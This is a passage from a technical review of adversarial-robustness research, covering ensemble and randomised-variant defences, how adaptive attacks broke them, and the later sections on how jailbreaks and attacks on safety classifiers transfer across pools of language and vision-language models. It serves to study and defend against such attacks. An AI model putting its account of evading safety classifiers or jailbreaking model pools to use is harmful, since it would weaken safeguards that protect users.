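The average picks "car" and CrossMax picks "cat". If the attacker raises layer C's score for "car" from 20 to 25, the CrossMax result doesn't change. The gradient through that score is therefore zero, so it gives the attacker no information about how to change layers A and B, which would also have to change. The property that stops one layer from dominating thus also makes a successful attack harder to find by following gradients.

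The other half of the defence is to give the network a stack of four copies of each image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. The system adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan retrained a ResNet152 on these stacks, combined its layers with CrossMax, and then used CrossMax again to combine three of these networks.

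Without adversarial training, this system kept 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences, with a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy was 90% and 68%. The best adversarially trained networks on a public leaderboard kept 74% and 43% under attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that attacks on their networks produced changes a person could recognise as features of the new class. They took this as further evidence of robustness, because robust networks often have this property.

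### How the defence broke

Three months later, "Gradient Masking All-at-Once: Ensemble Everything Everywhere Is Not Robust", by a group that included Carlini and Tramèr, reported an attack that cut the defence's accuracy to almost zero. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and a bug in the first version made each round measure the budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The change could therefore grow by 8/255 per round, up to 160/255. Fort (2025) reports in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that he found the mistake when he reran the code and measured changes of 8/255, 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255 after the first four rounds. The group acknowledged the error.

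The corrected paper, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, added three researchers who had attacked the defence independently. The team first tested whether the original evaluation could have found adversarial examples. They rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one for only 60% of images. They also plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. The surface became much smoother when they held the random changes to the input fixed, so most of the spikes came from that randomness.

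They then trained the defence with its official code and attacked it on 100 test images from each dataset, always within 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, transferred to the defence | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
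| Also more averaging, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from transfer. Zhang and colleagues made a copy of the defence that used a plain average, which has useful gradients, in place of CrossMax. They computed the attack on this copy and applied the result to the real defence. The copy had the same weights and layers, so it was an almost perfect surrogate. Attacks computed on it worked better than attacks computed on the defence itself, which shows that CrossMax had been hiding adversarial examples more than removing them.

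Using the better of two attacks on each image reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. The test used only 100 images, so these figures are uncertain by a couple of points. An ordinary network would normally keep about 0%, so the design may give a little real protection, but far less than adversarial training does. Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger systems behind Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best results, whose weights and training code weren't public. They did show that recognisable changes don't guarantee robustness, since this defence has them and still fails, as did an earlier defence called ME-Net.

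Fort's own properly bounded attack on a stronger version, which combined all 54 layers of the network, left more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure he called preliminary. That isn't far from Zhang and colleagues' 14%, given that the attack and the network both differed, and is less than half the original 48%.

Fort also questions whether all the remaining failures are errors. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images, a house that the network classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Choosing from a short list of labels, the audience gave the same answers as the network. If a change within 8/255 can alter what people see in an image as small as 32 by 32 pixels, some successful attacks may have changed the true class. But two images and a short list of labels are weak evidence. Among the examples that Zhang and colleagues published, some perturbations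 resemble the new class and others look like noise.

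## Picking a network variant at random, or giving each device its own

A developer can train several complete networks, or variants, for the same task and use only one on each input, rather than running them all as an ensemble. The developer can pick the variant at random for every input, as with the four branches that Huang and colleagues trained, or assign one to each device, so that two customers with the same phone model run different weights. In both cases, the developer hopes that an attacker who obtains one variant will rarely fool the others.

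### What ten variants are worth

Suppose a developer has ten variants. An attack computed on one of them fools that variant 95% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. The attacker holds one variant and doesn't know which one the target runs. The average success rate is

(1/10) × 95% + (9/10) × 15% = 9.5% + 13.5% = 23%

More than half of the 23% comes from transfer, so adding variants soon stops helping much. With 100 variants the average is 15.8%, and it stays above 15% however many are added. Cutting the transfer rate to 5% would help more, because the average with ten variants would then be 14%.

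An attacker who holds several variants can compute one perturbation against all of them. If it still fools each held variant 95% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, the average climbs in a straight line:

| Variants held, out of ten | Average success against a random variant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 95% |

Both figures may differ for real attacks. Attacks computed on several surrogates usually transfer better, which would raise the 15%. But fooling many variants at once can require a larger perturbation, as it does with the members of an ensemble, and that would lower the 95%.

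An attack's average success rate is the same whether the developer picks a variant for each query or for each device, but the attacker's options are different. Suppose an altered image fools only the variant that the attacker holds. If the system picks a variant for each query, every submission has a one in ten chance of success, and 22 submissions give a 90% chance of at least one success. If each device keeps one variant, resubmitting the image doesn't help, but the attack always works on the tenth of devices that run the captured variant. Picking for each query is better for the defender when the attack has to work repeatedly. For example, the same perturbation would have a one in 100,000 chance of hiding a stop sign from a car's camera for five frames in a row.

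A device that picks a variant at random has to store all ten, so an attacker who takes one device apart gets them all. A server can keep the variants out of reach, though one leak may expose the whole set. If each device has one fixed variant, an attacker buying devices at random needs about 29 on average to get all ten.

### Variants trained on one another's attacks

Srisakaokul, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MULDEF*, built a family of up to five networks and picked one at random for each input. They started from an ordinary network, attacked it, and trained a second network of the same architecture on the original images plus some of the attacked ones. They trained the third on attacks against the first two, and so on. Each new network resisted attacks on its predecessors but remained easy to fool with attacks computed on itself.

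Against PGD attacks computed on one network at a time, the five-network family kept 73.5% accuracy on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and 55.9% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.05. The CIFAR-10 result was close to the best possible on this test. The family was 73.2% accurate on clean images, so picking one of the five networks at random would have given only about 59% even if each attack had fooled only the network it was computed on.

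Srisakaokul and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack that follows the gradient of the sum of all five losses. Accuracy under PGD fell to 22.4% on MNIST and 22.7% on CIFAR-10. These figures may still be too high. A budget of 1.0 on MNIST lets the attacker replace the picture completely, so an effective attack should leave no accuracy, but the adaptive attack left about 3%. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary PGD left 15.2% on the single undefended network. Accuracy under the non-adaptive attacks levelled off at seven to ten networks.

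Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, proposed fixed variants for separate deployments and trained them together to resist one another's attacks. For each pair of variants i and j, they added the penalty

max( Lᵢ(x + ε · ∇ₓLⱼ, y) − Lᵢ(x, y), 0 )

The term x + ε · ∇ₓLⱼ is the image after one step along variant j's gradient. The penalty is positive only if that step raises variant i's loss, so each variant learns a gradient that does not raise the others' loss. A second version imitates FGSM but replaces the sign with a smooth function. Training also penalised gradient alignment for about the first eight epochs (passes through the training data).

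With three variants, accuracy under seven-step PGD attacks transferred between variants was 21% with the alignment penalty alone, 85.9% with the transfer penalties alone, and 96.2% with the two combined. As in earlier experiments, reducing gradient alignment was not enough by itself to prevent transfer.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031. The last column averages over every pairing of attacked and deployed variants, including pairs where the two are the same.

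| Set of variants | Clean accuracy | Attack on a different variant | Random variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disjoint | 94.1% | 95.8% | 63.9% |
| 5 disjoint | 93.7% | 93.8% | 75.1% |
| 8 disjoint | 93.5% | 89.9% | 78.7% |
| 3 adversarially trained | 85.2% | 59.0% | 54.5% |

The last column uses the same arithmetic as the ten-variant example. Each disjoint variant has zero accuracy under an attack made for it, so a set of eight averages seven eighths of 89.9%, or 78.7%. The adversarially trained networks do worse on average, but they keep about half their accuracy even when the attacker has the exact network being attacked.

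With three variants, accuracy was oddly higher under a transferred attack than on clean images, reaching 98.6% with FGSM. The attacker computes the gradient using the true label, so the perturbation contains information about that label. The variants may have learned to use this information, since they were trained to classify one another's attacked images correctly. If so, they would be less resistant to attacks whose perturbations don't contain it.

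Abdelnabi and Fritz also tested an attacker who holds several of four variants and averages their outputs. An attacker holding variants 0 and 1 reduced both to 0.0% accuracy, while the other two kept 95.9% and 90.8%. With three held, the fourth kept 96.9%. With all four held, each kept at most 0.1%, so one perturbation within the usual budget was enough to fool them all. If the deployed variant is picked at random, average accuracy falls almost linearly, from about 70% with one variant held to 47% with two, 24% with three and about zero with four. Extra surrogates didn't make the attack transfer better to the remaining variants, though they did improve transfer in the ImageNet experiments.

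The attackers in this test had no training data and computed their attacks on the variants, so the experiment doesn't show how well the set would resist attacks computed on an ordinary network that the attacker trained separately. Making the set much larger would also be difficult. Training five variants with all the pairwise penalties reduced both clean accuracy and resistance to transfer, and Abdelnabi and Fritz had to sample three variants at each training step to scale further.

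### Why the standard attack missed

The accepted way to attack a system that picks a network at random was to average over the random choice, as the adaptive attack on MULDEF does. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) used linear classifiers to show why this attack can fail badly.

PGD on the average loss can overestimate the accuracy of a system that picks a variant at random. For example, two linear variants might have perpendicular gradients of norm 1 and margins of 0.5, and the attacker an ℓ2 budget of 0.6. A step directly against one variant's gradient lowers its score by 0.6 and fools it, so the system is wrong half the time. PGD on the average loss instead steps halfway between the two directions, which lowers each score by only 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42 and fools neither variant. The system therefore appears to be 100% accurate under attack when its true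 accuracy is 50%.

More computation doesn't help the attacker, because the halfway step has a higher average loss than the step that fools one variant (0.66 versus 0.61 with the usual logistic loss). Average loss is the wrong target because a random system's error rate depends on how many of its variants are wrong, and nearly fooling two variants doesn't raise it. In the general linear case, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that averaged PGD acts like PGD on an "auxiliary" classifier that may not be one of the system's variants. Training that pushes the variants' gradients apart makes the problem worse, because opposing gradients partly cancel when the attacker adds them.

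Their alternative, ARC, goes through the variants one at a time, starting with the one the system picks most often. For each variant, it estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary and moves the input just far enough in that variant's best attack direction to cross it. It keeps the new perturbation only if the system's expected accuracy doesn't rise. ARC then repeats this over many small steps.

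They tested ARC on a method from 2020 by Pinot and others, which pairs an adversarially trained network with a second network of the same architecture, trained on attacks against the first. The system picks the first about nine times in ten. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

| Network and dataset | Single adversarially trained network | Random pair, averaged PGD | Random pair, ARC |
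|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The random pair was three to five points worse than the single network, though it had seemed 10 to 15 points better. For ResNet-20, the pair's true figure is about nine tenths of the single network's 45.7%, which suggests that the second network contributed almost nothing when the system picked it. Running averaged PGD from ten random starting points made the pair look slightly safer still, at 62.95%, as expected if a higher average loss can mean fewer errors.

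The most telling test used three networks trained with DVERGE, which makes ensemble members rely on different features. Each network withstood about 87% of attacks computed on another network and none computed on itself. By the same arithmetic as in the ten-variant example, a random choice among the three should keep about 58% accuracy. Its measured accuracy was 43.4% against averaged PGD at 8/255 and 14.9% against ARC. Transfer rates between variants measure resistance to an attacker who optimises against one variant, and they are a poor guide to resistance against one who optimises against all three.

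### When a random choice can help

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when a random choice beats the best single variant. Let η₁ and η₂ be the adversarial risks of two variants, meaning the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool each one. Let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either variant but can't fool both with the same perturbation. A random choice beats the better variant exactly when

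P > |η₁ − η₂|

In that case, the best policy is to pick each variant half the time, and the risk is ½(η₁ + η₂ − P). If both variants have a risk of 50% and P is 10%, random choice lowers the risk only to 45%. If P is 50%, so that no perturbation fools both, the risk is 25%. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that a large P is hard to get because attacks transfer between variants.

If the variants are sorted from lowest risk to highest and η_k is the risk of the kth, no way of choosing among them at random can have a risk below the smallest value of η_k / k. For ten variants with a risk of 95% each, that limit is 9.5%, which is the risk in the ten-variant example with no transfer.

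Under this limit, the earlier result for the ResNet-20 pair couldn't have been right. The second network can be successfully attacked on every input, so its risk is 100%. Half of that is 50%, which is below the first network's risk of at least 54%. The pair's accuracy therefore can't exceed 50%, however often each network is picked, but averaged PGD had put it at 61.1%. A defender could have found the error without designing a new attack.

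Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method, BARRE. It trains the first variant with ordinary adversarial training. Each later variant starts from the previous one's weights and trains on attacks against the whole random system. BARRE also adjusts the probability of choosing each variant as it trains these later ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under the ARC attack, five ResNet-20 variants kept 47.4% accuracy, compared with 42.0% for a single adversarially trained network. Four ResNet-18 variants kept 52.1%, compared with 48.7%.

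These gains are small, and most of them don't depend on BARRE. When Dbouk and Shanbhag separately adversarially trained the same numbers of variants from different random starting weights, a random choice among them kept 45.8% and 51.4%. Random choice helps here because every variant is already fairly robust.

### Random filters in front of a fixed classifier

A developer can also keep one network and vary its input. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) puts four small filters in front of a frozen, pre-trained ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for each pass. Each filter runs the image through two convolutional layers and adds the output to the original image.

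If fᵢ is a filter and M the classifier, the attacker's gradient through that filter is

J_fᵢᵀ · J_Mᵀ · (gradient of the loss with respect to M's output)

where each J is a matrix of slopes. DRIFT reverses the order of a branched network, with the separate part next to the image and the shared part behind it, so each filter can turn the gradient in its own direction at the last step. Training penalises the squared cosine between the filters' gradients, both for the filters alone and for the whole path to the classifier's output. It also includes attacks computed on the bare classifier.

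Attacks computed through one filter often failed on another. With a ViT-B/16 classifier and a budget of 4/255, accuracy under such attacks was 71% to 77%, close to the 80.5% on clean images. With Inception-v3 it was 43% to 64%. Guesmi and Shafique also give a bound on transfer that shrinks with the squared cosine between two filters' gradients. But their argument approximates the loss as linear, which makes the damage shrink only with the cosine. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore scale the damage by 0.3, not 0.09.

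A white-box test of DRIFT averaged gradients over several random passes at each of 40 PGD steps. The ViT-B/16 system kept 57.6% accuracy with five passes, 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with 20. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 37.5% with five passes to 18.5% with 20. The paper's main comparison with other defences uses five passes. Its higher figures, such as 64.2% for ViT-B/16, come from an attack that also replaces part of the gradient with an approximation. That technique is meant for defences that have no usable gradient. DRIFT's filters have one, so the approximation only weakened the attack.

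With only four filters, the attacker can compute the exact average in four passes instead of sampling, and ARC could go through the filters one by one. DRIFT's own ablation shows why a stronger test is needed. On a ResNet, accuracy under the averaged attack was 3.7% without the terms that push gradients apart and 53.8% with them. The experiments can't show whether those terms made the system much more robust or created the conditions in which Dbouk and Shanbhag found that averaged attacks break down.

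### New weights for every device or every frame

With ten variants, a determined attacker can collect them all. DivNet, which Ying Meng and Qiang Zeng of George Mason University presented at the MobiSys conference in 2026, is meant to make that impossible for speech recognisers. According to the Polish news article *Bot może usłyszeć polecenie, którego ty nie słyszysz. Konieczna nowa ochrona* (Spider's Web), DivNet slightly changes weights in a trained network that matter little for ordinary speech but a lot for attacks. After an initial analysis, producing a new variant takes a few milliseconds and no retraining, and the variant runs as fast as the original. Meng and Zeng calculate that there are more possible variants than atoms in the observable universe. A manufacturer could put a different one on every device and replace it from time to time.

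The researchers tested DivNet on well-known speech recognisers, including Wav2Vec2 and DeepSpeech, using both digital recordings and sound played in real surroundings. In one demonstration, the original network recognises a hidden command to unlock a door, but two variants do not. Spider's Web reports that DivNet greatly reduced the success of attacks prepared for the original model, but gives no figure.

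Adding more variants can't stop every attack, though, because some attacks transfer between variants. In the ten-variant example, attacks would still succeed 15% of the time through transfer even with an unlimited number of variants. An attacker who knows the method can also generate many variants and search for a recording that fools most of them. Similarly, attacks on a changing ghost network transferred better than attacks on a fixed one. The defence is easiest when the attack was prepared only for the original model. Hidden commands are also harder to transfer because they must produce one particular sentence, and attacks with a chosen output transfer badly anyway.

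Still, changing only the weights may reduce transfer more in audio than in images. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) studies attacks on networks that remove background noise from recordings. The attacks try to turn the output into gibberish, not into a chosen sentence. Attacks transferred between different trained versions of one architecture, Demucs, were far weaker than white-box attacks.

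AdROD, by Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), generates new weights for every camera frame. It protects the object detectors that self-driving cars use to find things like stop signs, mainly against printed patches that make an object disappear. A small generator turns random noise into an update for each layer:

Θ′ = Θ + B·A

Θ is the layer's pre-trained weight matrix, and B and A are two thin matrices. AdROD gives them a width of four, so for a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the generator produces only 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. An attacker may know the whole method but not the noise used for the current frame.

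AdROD generates ten detectors instead of relying on a single random choice, and in its basic form it keeps any object that at least one of them finds. A patch therefore has to fool all ten to hide a stop sign. The same rule would help an attacker who wants the car to detect something that isn't there, since fooling one detector could be enough. AdROD isn't designed to stop such attacks.

Different weights alone turned out to be too weak. Wu and colleagues added what they call functional diversity, which shuffles the pixels inside each 4 × 4 block of the image in an order set by the same noise. Each detector learns to read its own shuffled version. Across a range of training settings, this cut attack success by an average of 26.3 points compared with weight diversity alone. It also lowered mAP, a standard score for detection accuracy, by 10.5 points. For one setting, the effects of the two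 parts on a patched stop sign were:

| Detector | Attack success | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.8% | 0.562 |
| Weight diversity only | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Pixel shuffling only | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Both | 19.5% | 0.424 |

A better rule for combining the ten detectors recovered most of the lost accuracy. It keeps confident detections, adds the few on which the detectors disagree most, and merges these with the original detector's output on the unshuffled image. This brought mAP back to 0.541, while attack success stayed at 19.5%.

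An attacker who optimised a patch against the original detector and two generated ones raised the success rate only to 25.7%. Using ten generated detectors lowered it to 15.3%. But the ten-detector patch hid the sign from the undefended detector only 22.2% of the time, even though the attack included that detector. The optimisation probably worked poorly, so a better one might find stronger patches. In an outside vehicle-security challenge, with a car moving at 20 km/h, a patch that worked on 75.9% of frames against the undefended detector still worked on 31.0% against AdROD.

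All these systems keep the architecture fixed. MULDEF, the disjoint models, the random pairs and DivNet vary only the weights, while DRIFT and AdROD also vary the input. Eight ResNets with identical layers could resist about 90% of one another's attacks, so variants don't need different architectures to have low transfer between them. Different architectures don't guarantee safety against a joint attack either, as Mahmood and colleagues showed by breaking a defense that chose randomly between a transformer and a convolutional network. In AdROD, shuffling the input helped more than changing the weights, which fits the earlier evidence that transfer falls most when two networks process the image differently. A developer can get some of that difference without changing the architecture, by scrambling the input and retraining.

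## Shared weaknesses in pools of models, including language models

The variants described so far came from one developer, who could train them to fail on different inputs. Most people use models from several companies that did not do this, and an attacker may want to fool as many of those models as possible. The attacker can use several inputs, so if one altered image fools half the models and another fools the rest, the attacker has fooled them all, although each image transfers only half the time. The relevant measure is then how many different inputs the attacker needs.

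### Counting the attacks

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of this called systemic adversarial robustness, or SAR. Take a pool of M models and a clean input x. For each altered input x′ within the budget, let C(x′) be the set of models that x′ fools. Then

SAR₁₋δ = (1/M) · min { |V| : the sets C(x′), for all x′ in V, together contain at least (1 − δ)M models }

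V is a collection of altered inputs, |V| is the number of inputs in it, and δ is the share of the pool that the attacker is allowed to miss. The figure for a whole pool is an average over many clean inputs.

Suppose a pool has eight models. One input fools models 1 to 4, another fools models 5 to 8, and no single input fools all eight. The attacker needs two inputs to fool every model, so SAR at full coverage is 2/8, or 0.25. If the attacker only needs to fool half the models, one input is enough and SAR is 0.125, the lowest value possible for eight models. If each model needed its own input, SAR would be 1.

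SAR is also set to 1 when no collection of inputs reaches the required coverage. If one input fools seven of the eight models and nothing fools the eighth, SAR is 1 at full coverage, even though seven models share a weakness, and 0.125 at 87.5% coverage. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore plot SAR over a range of coverage levels.

Finding the true minimum takes too long for realistic pools, so they estimate it greedily. They compute one attack against all the models at once, set aside the models it fools, attack the remaining ones together, and repeat until they reach the coverage they want. This can overestimate the minimum. In the example, suppose a third input fools models 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. The greedy method picks it first because it fools the most models, but then needs both of the other inputs to fool models 4, 7 and 8, so the estimate is 0.375 instead of 0.25.

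With a perfect joint attack, the greedy count is at most 1 + ln τ times the true minimum, where τ is the number of models to cover. For eight models, that factor is about 3.1. Real attacks are imperfect, and a weak one makes a pool look more diverse than it is, much as an unconverged attack made the ADP ensemble look robust. The attacks also use every model's weights or outputs, so SAR measures vulnerability to a well-informed attacker and reveals little about vulnerability to one who has only an outside surrogate.

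### Three pools of digit classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first measured SAR on MNIST with three pools of 20 networks:

| What differs between the networks | Architecture | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | One fully connected design | 98.0% |
| Also training images, augmentation and weight decay | The same design | 98.3% |
| Also architecture | 16 convolutional and 4 fully connected networks | 99.2% |

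They attacked the pools with PGD and counted a network as fooled when its answer changed. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the pool with mixed architectures had a much higher SAR than the other two, and its SAR remained the highest at larger budgets.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of architectural variety, because the first two pools contain only fully connected networks, while four fifths of the third are convolutional. Convolutional networks are better at reading digits and may be individually harder to fool. In Tramèr and colleagues' model-free attack on MNIST, the convolutional network was much more robust than the fully connected one. A pool of more robust networks can need more attacks even if its members all have the same weaknesses. Separating the effect of variety from that of individual robustness would also require a pool of 20 convolutional networks with the same design but varied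 training.

Their distillation test is more informative about architecture because it keeps the architectures the same. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They further trained the mixed pool's 20 networks on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single ResNet-18. Attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before, but it took substantially fewer distinct attacks to fool 85% of the pool. Mixing architectures therefore didn't prevent the networks from sharing more weaknesses after distillation. Part of the effect may come from the images instead of the teacher, since all 20 students saw the same new images.

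### Language models trained on the same teacher

The equivalent attack on a language model is often a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and counted a model as compromised when a separate classifier labeled its answer harmful.

They tested a pool of eight models from five developers and a pool of six, of which five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. They measured each pool as it was, again after training every member on outputs of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and once more after further training on outputs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the mean number of attacks needed:

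| Pool and coverage | Original | After R1 | After R1, then Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, all compromised | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models, half compromised | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models, all compromised | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models, half compromised | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

The last column doesn't show the effect of Claude's outputs alone, because the models had already trained on R1's. In the pool of eight, the R1 step caused most of the fall, 25% at full coverage, and the Claude step caused another 6%. In the pool of six, the R1 step caused a fall of 6% and the Claude step 44%. The R1 step may have had a small effect there because five closely related models had less diversity to lose. Why the Claude step then had such a large effect on that pool is unclear.

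A pool can also become easier to cover without its models becoming more alike. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can weaken a model's refusals whatever text it trains on. The comparison is between each pool before and after fine-tuning, with no matching pool trained on unrelated text. SAR is sensitive to weaker refusals. Suppose each of eight models independently resists every attack on a given request 10% of the time. At least one model then resists every attack on 57% of requests, and each of those requests counts as eight attacks. If the other requests take two attacks each, the mean is 5.4. If training lowers the 10% to 5%, the 57% falls to 34% and the mean falls to 4.0. This is close to the measured fall from 5.408 to 4.072, although the example assumes no change in how much the models share.

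Two of the results are hard to explain this way. At half coverage, one hard-to-attack model makes no difference, yet the number of attacks needed in the pool of eight still fell by 27%. In the invented example, individual robustness halves while SAR falls by only a quarter, but in the measurements on a pool of ten small models, SAR fell more than individual robustness. Training on R1's outputs lowered individual robustness by 5.3% and SAR at 85% coverage by 15.0%. So the models probably did come to share more weaknesses, though it is uncertain how much of the fall in the larger pools comes from that.

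### Why shared training data can cancel differences in design

Architecture affects which functions a network learns easily, but the training data determines which function it is pushed to learn. Student models with the same teacher all learn to imitate the same function, whatever their architecture. An attacker who changes the input exploits that function, so the differences in architecture may not matter.

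Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, work out the extreme case, where two networks compute exactly the same function in different ways. Let the first network compute features φ(x) and multiply them by weights w. The second stores the same features in different coordinates, given by an invertible matrix Q, and adjusts its weights to match:

f(x) = w · φ(x)  and  f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

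Suppose one network has features φ(x) = (2, 1) and weights w = (1, 3), so it outputs 2 + 3 = 5. A second network halves the first feature and doubles the second, giving features (1, 2), and has weights (2, 1.5), so it also outputs 5. An altered input that changes the first network's features to (2, −1) changes the second's to (1, −2). Both outputs drop to −1, so the attack transfers perfectly. But adding (0, −2) directly to each network's features lowers the first network's output to −1 and the second's only to 2.

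For a random rotation Q in H dimensions, such an internal attack typically keeps about √(2/(πH)) of its damage when transferred, or 1.2% when H is 4,096. Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Attacks on the image transferred, but attacks on the internal features mostly didn't.

Real students only approximate their teacher, and two models can agree on ordinary inputs but respond differently to altered ones, so experiments are needed to show whether imitation on harmless inputs is enough to spread weaknesses. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) trained models on answers to harmless instructions from a model in a different family, using three pairs across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student worked on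 the teacher more often after this training than before. The students never saw the teacher's response to a harmful request, so they can't have learned the shared weakness from examples of it.

Angell and colleagues also measured how similarly the models represented prompts. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly. They scored two models by dividing the number of prompts their lists shared by the number of distinct prompts across both lists. Training a Qwen model on Gemma's answers raised this score from 0.28 to 0.42, which corresponds to going from roughly 44 to 59 shared prompts out of 100.

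Across 20 open models and 380 pairings, none of the very similar pairs had poor attack transfer. Transfer varied a lot between dissimilar models, so low similarity doesn't guarantee protection. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But all 20 models are transformers, so the results don't show how well attacks would transfer to a radically different design after the same training.

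Common ancestry has an even stronger effect. Gupta and colleagues made 13 versions of one Llama model by fine-tuning it on three datasets. Attacks on the models' internal representations transferred consistently between those versions, but overwhelmingly failed to transfer between models from separate developers.

### Safety classifiers of two designs

Developers often put a separate classifier in front of a language model to judge whether a request is harmful, and two classifiers of different designs might seem safer than two of the same design. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small networks with the same architecture that read a text and output a score. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models about a hundred times larger. Leong attacked DeBERTa and used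 the 49 harmful requests that it then scored as "safe".

The measure was disagreement, the gap between two classifiers' scores on the same attacked request. If an attack makes DeBERTa label a request safe while another classifier still labels it harmful, the gap is wide and the attack hasn't transferred. Whether the two classifiers came from the same architectural family explained 1.1% of the variance in disagreement (p = 0.070). The widest average gap, 0.899 on a scale from 0 to 1, was between DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, the two classifiers with the same design.

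Leong warns against concluding that architecture is irrelevant. The six pairs reuse the same four models and the same requests, so they are not six independent tests, and a p-value of 0.070 can't show that an effect is absent. Every attack was aimed at one classifier, and three of the six pairs don't include it, which dilutes any effect that design might have on transfer from that classifier.

Another of Leong's tests is more consistent with architecture reducing transfer. None of 50 attacks that had fooled DeBERTa fooled Llama Guard, so the true transfer rate is below about 7% with 95% confidence. But the two models differ in size, training data and how they split text into pieces, as well as in architecture, and the test doesn't show which difference protected Llama Guard. It also doesn't cover attacks developed against both models together. When Leong tried a joint attack on two versions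 of one DeBERTa network, it got past both on 6 of the 13 requests that both had originally judged harmful. Attacking one version alone got past both on 1 of 6. The samples are too small to compare those rates closely, and nobody has run the joint attack on classifiers from different families.

### Models that take pictures as well as text

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and responds in text. In a common design, a vision network turns the picture into features, and a small connector converts them into a form accepted by a language model, which writes the answer. Attacks usually transfer to some extent between image classifiers, as do text jailbreaks between language models, so one might expect a picture that jailbreaks one vision-language model to jailbreak others.

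Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models. Each image worked on the model they had computed it for but on hardly any other, even when the models shared a vision network or a language model.

In these tests, some jailbreaks transferred, but only between near-copies, meaning models that started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data. These raised harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Changing from one training stage to two stopped transfer altogether. Attacking eight near-copies at once produced pictures that worked on another near-copy.

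Schaeffer and colleagues also attacked three varied groups of eight models. In each group, a single picture jailbroke all eight, and finding it took about as many steps as attacking one model. The picture failed on every model outside the group. Transfer between the members of such a group is nearly zero, but the group's SAR is 0.125, the lowest possible. A developer who measured only transfer would think the eight models very diverse, even though anyone with all their weights could jailbreak them with one picture.

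The same distinction between attacks on the input and attacks on internal features may explain the failures. Gupta and colleagues argue that each system passes pictures to its language model through its own connector, so a picture amounts to a change in the language model's internal features. Text arrives in a form that all the models share. They computed text jailbreaks on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign of better transfer between systems with the same language model, while the vision network seemed not to matter. Attacks on the features after the connector, instead of on the picture, also transferred. All of these systems had separate connectors, so the explanation may not hold for models that learn pictures and text together from the start.

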